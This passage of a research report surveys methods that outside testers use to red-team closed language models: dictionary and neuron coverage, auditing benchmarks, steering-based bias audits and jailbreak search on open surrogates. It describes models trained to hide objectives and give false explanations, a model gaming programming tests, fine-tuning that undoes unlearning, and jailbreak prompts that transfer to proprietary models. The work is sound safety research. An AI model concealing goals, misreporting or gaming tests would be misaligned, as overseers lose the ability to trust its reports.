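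For closed models, the public has seen descriptions of features but not the tools to compute them. In 2024 Anthropic put a catalogue of Claude Sonnet's features online. Readers can view 1,000 randomly chosen features from each training run, according to a comment under *i am the golden gate bridge*, a post about that work. The sample is a good way to judge how understandable the features are, but nobody can use it to measure coverage because it doesn't include the encoder. A developer could publish the encoder without the model's weights, but testers would still need the activations.

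A tester who trains a dictionary through an interface needs far more data than a search does. The illustrative search of 10,000 prompts produced 164 gigabytes of raw activations at one layer. Training on 9 billion tokens, as He and colleagues did, would produce 147 terabytes at the same 8,192 numbers per token, or 900 times as much. Transferring that would take about two weeks at one gigabit per second. *Less is Enough* used 113 million tokens, which would come to just under 2 terabytes, so a well-funded tester could train a modest dictionary for one layer if the interface allowed that volume. An interface designed for a few thousand prompts probably wouldn't. The developer could instead run the tester's training code on its own machines and return only the finished dictionary.

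The developer is in the best position to train the sparse autoencoder, but testers can't count on it having done so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into components and now gives more weight to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring methods that read activations directly. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both companies may still be training sparse autoencoders, but these changes make it less likely that every new model will come with a large, well-labelled one that an external tester could borrow.

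### What a tester takes on trust

The most basic uncertainty about a supplied dictionary is how much it leaves out. There are two common ways to measure this, and He and colleagues report both. The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction *ĥ* with a crude guess that always predicts the average activation *h̄*:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (sum of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

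A perfect reconstruction has a variance explained of 1. The other measure replaces *h* with *ĥ* in the model and records how much worse its next-token predictions become. The two measures can give different results. When He and colleagues let more features be active, the variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally improved. A developer who reports only the variance explained could therefore make a weak dictionary look as good as a better one.

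A small rise in prediction error can also equate to a large loss of training compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the point seemed correct but that the right curve is usually hard to find. The figures are two years old and may be too pessimistic for newer dictionaries, but Bushnaq's reasoning still applies. Cutting a model's error gets harder as the error falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

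A coverage search misses anything in *h* − *ĥ*. If a prompt makes the model do something new that no feature describes, the program detects only familiar features and discards the prompt. A tester who has the raw activations and the decoder can partly make up for this by also keeping prompts with unusually large reconstruction errors, which can't be computed from the active features alone.

Labels are another weak point. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that a label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly describes when the feature is active, but not what it does to the model's output. Liu and Deng looked at the tokens each feature would make more likely and counted the feature as "semantic" if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few of them. On average, 24% of features in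 Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met both criteria.

Those percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each criterion. Features that fail may still be useful, since some may affect which earlier words the model attends to. But the test does pick out a real difference, because when Liu and Deng switched off features that passed, the score of the expected token changed more than it did for comparable features that failed, in 88% to 100% of pairs. An external tester may not be able to repeat this check, because it requires the model's tables for turning tokens into vectors and back, as well as the ability to change activations. With read-only access, a tester can write new passages about burglary and see whether the burglary feature responds, which checks when the feature is active but not what it does.

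Features also respond to how a request is presented. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts in six ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the prompt in a different format or changing its punctuation. They ran the variants through 27 public dictionaries for eight language models. In every dictionary, changes of context and format shifted features more than small edits to the wording. A coverage search could therefore easily reward an old request placed in a new context or format.

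The remedy of putting harmless prompts in the same wrappers and ignoring whatever features they activate would probably discard too much. Mei and Ma also trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the features. Features that shifted repeatedly contributed more than ten times as much to changes in the classifiers' scores as other features with the same weight. Some of the shifts may therefore matter for safety even when the request is the same.

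A dictionary also depends on its training text and its random starting point. If the text contains few jailbreak attempts, the dictionary may have no features for what happens inside the model during one. However, in a study by He and colleagues, dictionaries trained only on educational web text still contained features that made the models refuse when amplified. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across different random seeds. A single dictionary is therefore one of many possible lists of what the model represents. A tester could ask for two dictionaries with different seeds and keep a prompt if it activates something new in either, which would roughly double the small amount of compute needed to run the encoder.

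All these problems can arise even with an honest supplier. Ahlers and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a dictionary can also be tampered with, so its origin matters as well as its quality.

### Could neurons replace the dictionary?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. If they are right, a tester could measure coverage on the neurons themselves, which would require activations but no dictionary.

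*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, examines neuron "poles", counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as one thing.

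*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, has firmer numbers. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped in writing text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This last result is especially relevant to red-teaming, because a tester who finds an uncovered neuron needs a way to write prompts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues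 acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Other groups have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse an account of how a model produces an output as sparse autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

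One of their examples shows why this doesn't settle the matter for coverage. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its output is easy to understand because it is the same in both cases. But once a Bible question has activated the neuron, a coverage program marks it as covered, so a later prompt about cracking passwords adds no coverage by activating it again. The program would have to use other neurons to tell the two prompts apart.

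*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the first post by a new account on the forum LessWrong, presents the strongest numerical challenge to the sparsity claim. It tests the claim on 23 open models, with Tigges and colleagues' 2.9% rise in error as the limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of models that are not mixtures of experts showed the same pattern, with the number increasing between 1.4-fold and sixfold. The post also reports that Tigges and colleagues' own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, once the count includes an expert that is always on. These results concern how many neurons matter at once and do not test whether each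 neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study next.

Coverage depends heavily on how many neurons are active at once. If each token activated a random 21.5% of a model's neurons, 20 tokens would cover about 99% of them, leaving the search almost nothing to target. With a dictionary of 65,536 features and 80 active per token, the same 20 tokens would cover at most 2.4%. Real activations are not random, so neuron coverage would rise more slowly, and a tester can also choose to count only very strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its values, which suggests where to set the thresholds, but the tester would need to know each neuron's normal range to set them.

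Some researchers think the broader claims go too far. According to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside top models is understood. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the unpublished architectures of closed models, but expects that at least some of the methods do.

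Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes and testers can read them directly, a dictionary may still be useful for the residual stream, the vectors that pass between layers. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models pack extra concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where packing would create too much noise.

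Without a dictionary, the tester would also have to ask for activations from every layer to measure neuron coverage of the whole model. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so raw values at two bytes each come to roughly 2.7 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. If the developer's server applied the thresholds and returned one bit per neuron for the whole prompt, this would fall to about 170 kilobytes. To target particular kinds of harm, the tester would still need descriptions of the neurons, which can be wrong, just as feature labels can. However, the tester would have less to take on trust, because neurons are part of the model under test. They have no reconstruction error, and no supplier chooses their number or random seed.

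## Whether access to internals helps testers find more failures

Developers must do extra work to give outsiders activations, gradients or a dictionary, and sharing them may weaken the developers' security. The access is justified only if it helps testers find failures they would otherwise miss. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does by planting a known behaviour in a model and seeing who can find it.

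### Finding a planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describe an "auditing game." Reward models are programs that score a model's replies during training. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even where the ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

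This result seems to favour white-box access, but the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, so the data may have mattered more than the activations. Only one team worked without access, and its failure may have been due to less skill or worse luck. The same people cannot repeat the exercise under different conditions because they now know the answer.

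In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in a particular context.

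The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and two learned it from 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained the model to imitate replies with the confessions edited out, and the stronger method also penalised the original confessions.

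The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it investigated one model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added one of three other black-box tools:

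- **Prefilling** forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message.
- **Text completion** makes it continue raw text with no chat format.

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion did not help when the agent had to operate the tool itself, and the success rate stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. When a second model wrote batches of 20 or 100 varied inputs for the tool, the success rate rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user sampling and 58.0% for text completion.

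The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and two used steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The other two were the logit lens, which translates activations from partway through the model into the tokens they make more likely, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language.

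| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Milder | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. One steering tool, meant to make the model more honest, caused much of the loss, with a success rate of only 22.3%. Based on the figures, the other four tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

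Text completion's 58.0% success rate also depends heavily on the target. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that learned from documents, which implies about 31% on the groups that learned from transcripts. A model trained on raw documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, which combined transcripts with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best resembles a future frontier model.

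The comparison was also uneven. The batched black-box tools could try up to 100 new inputs per call, on topics the agent could suggest. The sparse autoencoder tool returned features for the same 50 prompts every time, and the agent could not run its own prompts through it. The autoencoder was trained on activations from the original Llama model, not the altered versions under test, so it may have lacked features for whatever the extra training had added.

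AuditBench is still good evidence that testers should ask for better black-box access before asking for activations. Prefilling and raw text completion require control over the text the model receives, which many chat services do not offer, but they do not expose the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues describe ordinary chat, the most limited access they tested, as similar to what most commercial interfaces provide.

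### What the replies alone reveal

An interpretability tool can seem useful when it only reveals what a good question would have revealed anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, and they designed an experiment to remove it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might decide to violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

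A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident false explanation that named unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanation. An auditor, GPT-5.1, saw a model's answers to ten random cases and inferred a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 other cases. Every auditor saw the same ten answers. Some also saw the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool for those cases, so any improvement had to come from this extra information.

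The table gives the percentage of the 90 decisions that each auditor predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two points.

| What the auditor had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Answers and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
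| Answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten answers, analysed by a decision-tree program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. When it gave no explanation or a false one, AI auditors did best with gradient methods, which measure how strongly each field affects the decision. Relevance patching, a refined version of these methods, beat the ten answers alone by about four to five points in those two conditions, and by about ten points when the auditor had only three answers. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a model's computation, gave no reliable benefit.

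The last row of the table suggests that some of the gain from gradients was possible without access to internals. The decision-tree program used no internals and no language model, but it was designed on the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. It came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. Real testers rarely know the form of the rule they are looking for, so they would find it harder to learn as much from ten answers.

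Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *Y* is the model's answer to a new case *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the set of answers the tester already has and *V* is the model's explanation. The term *I* is the information *W* adds about *Y* once the tester knows *X*, *D* and *V*, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the tool adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it adds no information, even the best possible tester gains nothing, however much of the model the tool can read. The formula assumes that testers use their information perfectly, which real testers do not.

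In *Pando*, only the two gradient methods clearly helped. This is the paper's most important detail for external testers, because an interface built only for measuring coverage, which needs no gradients, would exclude both methods. However, *Pando* used artificial rules and small models, and the auditors could not choose their own cases.

### Evidence that testers fail to use

In AuditBench, some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

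Agents often did not use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The batched version reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents, but an agent that had to operate the tool itself succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then spent time investigating them. In the group with the milder training on documents, honesty steering lowered success by 11 points. In another configuration, agents that read summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

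Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder tool gave the agent a directly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the behaviour, but the agent had to pick this label out from many others and think of a specific test.

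Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On the version with milder training on documents, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With the sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with batched prefilling and batched text completion.

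A more capable agent would probably make better use of these tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. But Zhong and colleagues found evidence that the tools are also part of the problem. They checked how well each tool's scores separated the fields in a model's hidden rule from the irrelevant ones. Gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, so even a more capable auditor could not have identified the right fields from the autoencoder scores.

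The researchers also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. Its attempts with sparse autoencoder features failed. Its best version of the auditor beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Testing on planted behaviours may make tools that read activations look more effective than they are. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusual content in its activations that is unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. A tester can often find the word by reading which concepts are active just before the reply and picking one that appears nowhere in the conversation. They note that similar strategies work on the models from Marks and colleagues'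 game.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for odd behaviours that arose naturally, mostly in real users' conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code and misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

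The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text.

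None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Results for GPT-5.5 were similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, falling from 0.793 to 0.746 with sparse autoencoders and to 0.654 with natural-language autoencoders. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool made no improvement.

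The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the cause in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

Descriptions of Gemma's activations could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, tend to set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Given only the conversation, it had correctly guessed that the default mattered.

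This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but the test has limits. Testers who can send prompts to the model can try the edit themselves, so they do not need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. Internals may be more valuable where no such experiment is possible. For instance, some developers have used them to study whether a model has silently recognised that it is being tested.

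People often defend interpretability tools as a source of ideas that testers can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and the test began with a behaviour that someone had already noticed, whereas a red-teamer often has no behaviour to describe yet. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may help generate ideas about hidden quirks.

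Some evidence supports this more limited use. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. An external tester would need activations from both versions of the model to do the same. The method may also work less well when training changes many things at once.

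### Changing activations and weights

Reading activations is the least intrusive form of access to internals. Testers who can change them can look for effects that their prompts might miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed activations to look for gender and racial bias in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The four simulated tasks were criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions.

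The usual black-box test changes a word such as "male" to "female" in the prompt and compares the results. Cyberey and colleagues instead removed explicit mentions of gender from the prompt and changed how strongly the model represented it:

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

Here *h* is the activation vector and *v* is a direction that represents gender in the model. The vector *u* is *v* scaled to length 1, and *ρ* is how far *h* already lies along that direction from a neutral point. Subtracting *ρu* removes the prompt's gender signal. The tester then adds a chosen amount, *λ*, which runs from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The bias score is the slope of the model's output against *λ*. If gender doesn't affect the output, the slope is zero.

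For credit scoring, the researchers used profiles of 1,000 loan applicants. The table gives bias scores in percentage points. A negative score means the model predicted bad credit less often for women than for men.

| Model | Gender written in the prompt | Steering | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
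| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

For Llama, the usual test found almost no bias, while steering suggested a substantial amount. The last column shows a second black-box test, in which the researchers gave the applicants first names from the extremes of US birth records. This test recovered most of the effect for Llama. For Fin-Llama3, a finance model, it reversed the sign of the usual test's result, which brought it into line with steering. This is good evidence that steering detected a dependence on gender that ordinary prompts can also trigger. A tester could therefore have found the bias without access to internals, though steering gave a reason to look for it.

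The names result is sensitive to the choice of names, however. When the researchers included all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. The columns are also not quite on the same scale, because steering gives a slope and the other two tests give differences between groups.

The size of a steering score also depends on how the tester obtains the direction. In the criminal trials, steering Saul-7B, a legal model, from white to black raised its conviction score by 19.66 points with a direction derived from dialect samples, but by only 4.62 with one derived from texts about racial identity. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the layers and scaling. The black-box scores differed even more, at 2.91 when the researchers varied the defendant's dialect and −14.70 when they stated the defendant's race. Both steering scores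 were positive, but neither steering nor black-box testing reliably estimates how biased the model would be in use.

Zora Che and colleagues made a broader case for intrusive tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They attacked models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove harmful knowledge. Five of their attacks altered prompts, and six tampered with activations or weights. The success of the tampering attacks helped predict the success of other prompt attacks and usually gave a cautious estimate of the risk. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps.

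A tester can use tampering to estimate how much harmful ability remains in a model when the available prompts fail to bring it out. This is useful because failed prompt attacks cannot prove that no prompt would succeed. But tampering does not find such a prompt, and it requires being able to change the model's activations or fine-tune it.

### Using internals to guide the search

None of these studies tested whether activation coverage makes red-teaming more productive. AuditBench ran the sparse autoencoder on a fixed set of prompts, and *Pando* used random cases. Karvonen and colleagues started from behaviours that an AI had already found, and Cyberey and colleagues chose in advance which concepts to test. The weak results for sparse autoencoders therefore do not rule out using them in a search, where the program only has to detect that a prompt has activated something new, not explain why.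 *NeuronFuzz* does use activations to steer a search, but it looks for harmful prompts that the model fails to detect rather than for greater coverage.

The most direct evidence on whether coverage tracks failures in language models comes from Ren and colleagues, and it is mixed. They made small changes to test inputs, only some of which caused the models to give wrong answers. Adding the inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones, so a rise in coverage is weak evidence that a new prompt has caused a failure. Coverage tracked the variety of the inputs better, correctly ranking sets of inputs by how spread out they were in 44 of 56 comparisons. Using coverage to guide the search for errors also helped somewhat. Random alterations produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts on classification tasks, while a search guided by three coverage measures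 together produced 2,045, or 29% more. Basic neuron coverage alone did barely better than random alterations, with 1,604 errors. The other two measures, which count neurons pushed outside the range seen in training, produced 1,815 and 1,801. Guidance by all three measures also added about 265 seconds of computing, which a random search could have used for more attempts. The errors were wrong labels on tasks such as sorting news stories, and Ren and colleagues did not test whether the same guidance finds more harmful replies.

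## What outsiders can do with open models instead

An external tester without access to a closed model's internals can download an open-weight model and use all five powers on it. The tester can look for prompts that make the open model fail and try them on the closed one, run the closed model's transcripts through the open one, or study open models for general lessons. Access to the closed model's internals is a precondition for activation-guided red-teaming only if these substitutes fail. The substitutes also have to compete with good black-box tools, which did well in AuditBench without using any model's internals.

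### Searching on a surrogate

A surrogate model is an open-weight model that a tester studies in place of a closed one. *NeuronFuzz* scores prompts by the activity of neurons that respond to harmful intent, and it assumes access to the surrogate's weights, activations and gradients. Xu and colleagues ran it on five open models, where it found a working prompt for between 76% and 100% of the harmful requests they tried.

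Internals helped most on the models that were hardest to break. On three of the five models, the best method that used only the model's replies succeeded for 94% to 100% of requests, so *NeuronFuzz* had little room to improve on it. On the other two, *NeuronFuzz* raised the rate from 49% to 76% and from 48% to 96%. Much of this improvement came from gradients. In a longer run on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, removing them cut the success rate from 99% to 21%. A surrogate therefore gives testers valuable information, the gradients, that a developer's interface might not provide if it returned only activations.

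Xu and colleagues also tuned prompts on two open models together and sent them, unchanged, to six proprietary models. The best single prompt succeeded 44.1% of the time on average, and at least one of the best five succeeded for 60.0% of requests. Without the prompts, the same requests never succeeded. The single-prompt rate was 85.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.8% on LongCat-2.0 and 53.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 17% to 25% on the other three, which included Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the six models came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

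The drop from 76–100% to 44.1% overstates how much effectiveness the prompts lose in transfer. The higher figures come from a separate search for each request, while the 44.1% comes from a single prompt reused for all of them. When Xu and colleagues tuned reusable prompts for one open model at a time, the best five together succeeded for at least 82% of requests on that model. The 60.0% on proprietary models is more comparable to that figure.

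A prompt that works on the closed model is a valid finding about that model, even if the tester found it using an open one. The tester learns much less from a prompt that fails, because the closed model may be robust, it may have different weaknesses, or a filter may have blocked the prompt. The results don't show that searching on a surrogate beats a black-box search on the closed model, because the comparison was with bare requests. *NeuronFuzz* isn't designed to increase coverage, so it is still unclear whether prompts that add coverage on one model also do so on another.

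### Checking whether the surrogate is a good one

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often this happens across eleven models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Google. They asked questions about short passages that had one of two answers, and calculated each model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

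They then removed one sentence and recorded how much ℓ changed. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 20%, so ℓ is log(80/20), or about 1.39. If removing a sentence makes the probabilities equal, ℓ falls to 0, so that sentence contributed 1.39. Two models that rely on the same sentences should show similar changes.

The researchers scored agreement by *r*², the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median was 0.67 for answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. Across all pairs, the median for answers fell from 0.72 to between 0.41 and 0.50 when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer, while the median for sentence effects stayed near 0.43.

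Surrogates are more reliable for some prompts than for others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, it identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other two-thirds, it did so in 47% of cases.

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's validity instead of assuming it. Their test requires log-probabilities, so they had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them. A tester without log-probabilities could still do a cruder check by comparing which prompts the surrogate and the target refuse. The study also covered only classification tasks, so a surrogate that passes the test may still be a poor guide to the target's harmful replies.

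### Reading transcripts with an open model

A tester can also run the closed model's replies through an open model and apply that model's sparse autoencoder. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each feature's highest value in each text, then looked for features that were more common in one model's replies than in another's. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models. The method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the replies, and it cost between an eighth and a half as much.

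The researchers are clear that they are interpreting data, not the model that generated it. The features depend only on the text and the open model that processes it. If the closed model refuses the burglary and rash prompts with identical words, the open model assigns both replies the same features, whether one mechanism produced them or two. If the tester includes the prompts, the features will differ, but only because the prompts do. Dictionary coverage calculated this way measures how varied the transcripts are as the open model represents them, not the closed model's coverage.

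Measuring variety can still reveal that 10,000 prompts mostly repeat the same few topics, or that a new version of a model has started replying in an unusual way. The choice of dictionary also matters. Jiang and colleagues used one with 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions. They suggest the gap arose because Goodfire, the dictionary's maker, had removed many harmful features, which a red-teamer would particularly want.

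*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information transcripts lose. The researchers trained monitors to predict behaviour such as whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the computations that had produced the answer, and others used a replay, in which the same model processed an altered version of the transcript. Across four open models, monitors with the original computations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Monitors using replays that kept the wording but changed the formatting or added a system prompt scored 0.95 to 0.97, and those using paraphrased replays scored 0.87 to 0.91.

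These results suggest that the exact transcript preserves most of what a monitor needs, at least for these behaviours. But the replays ran on the target model, which an outsider with access only to an open model cannot run. The original computations also helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. Red-teamers often study such cases, because a small change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful reply.

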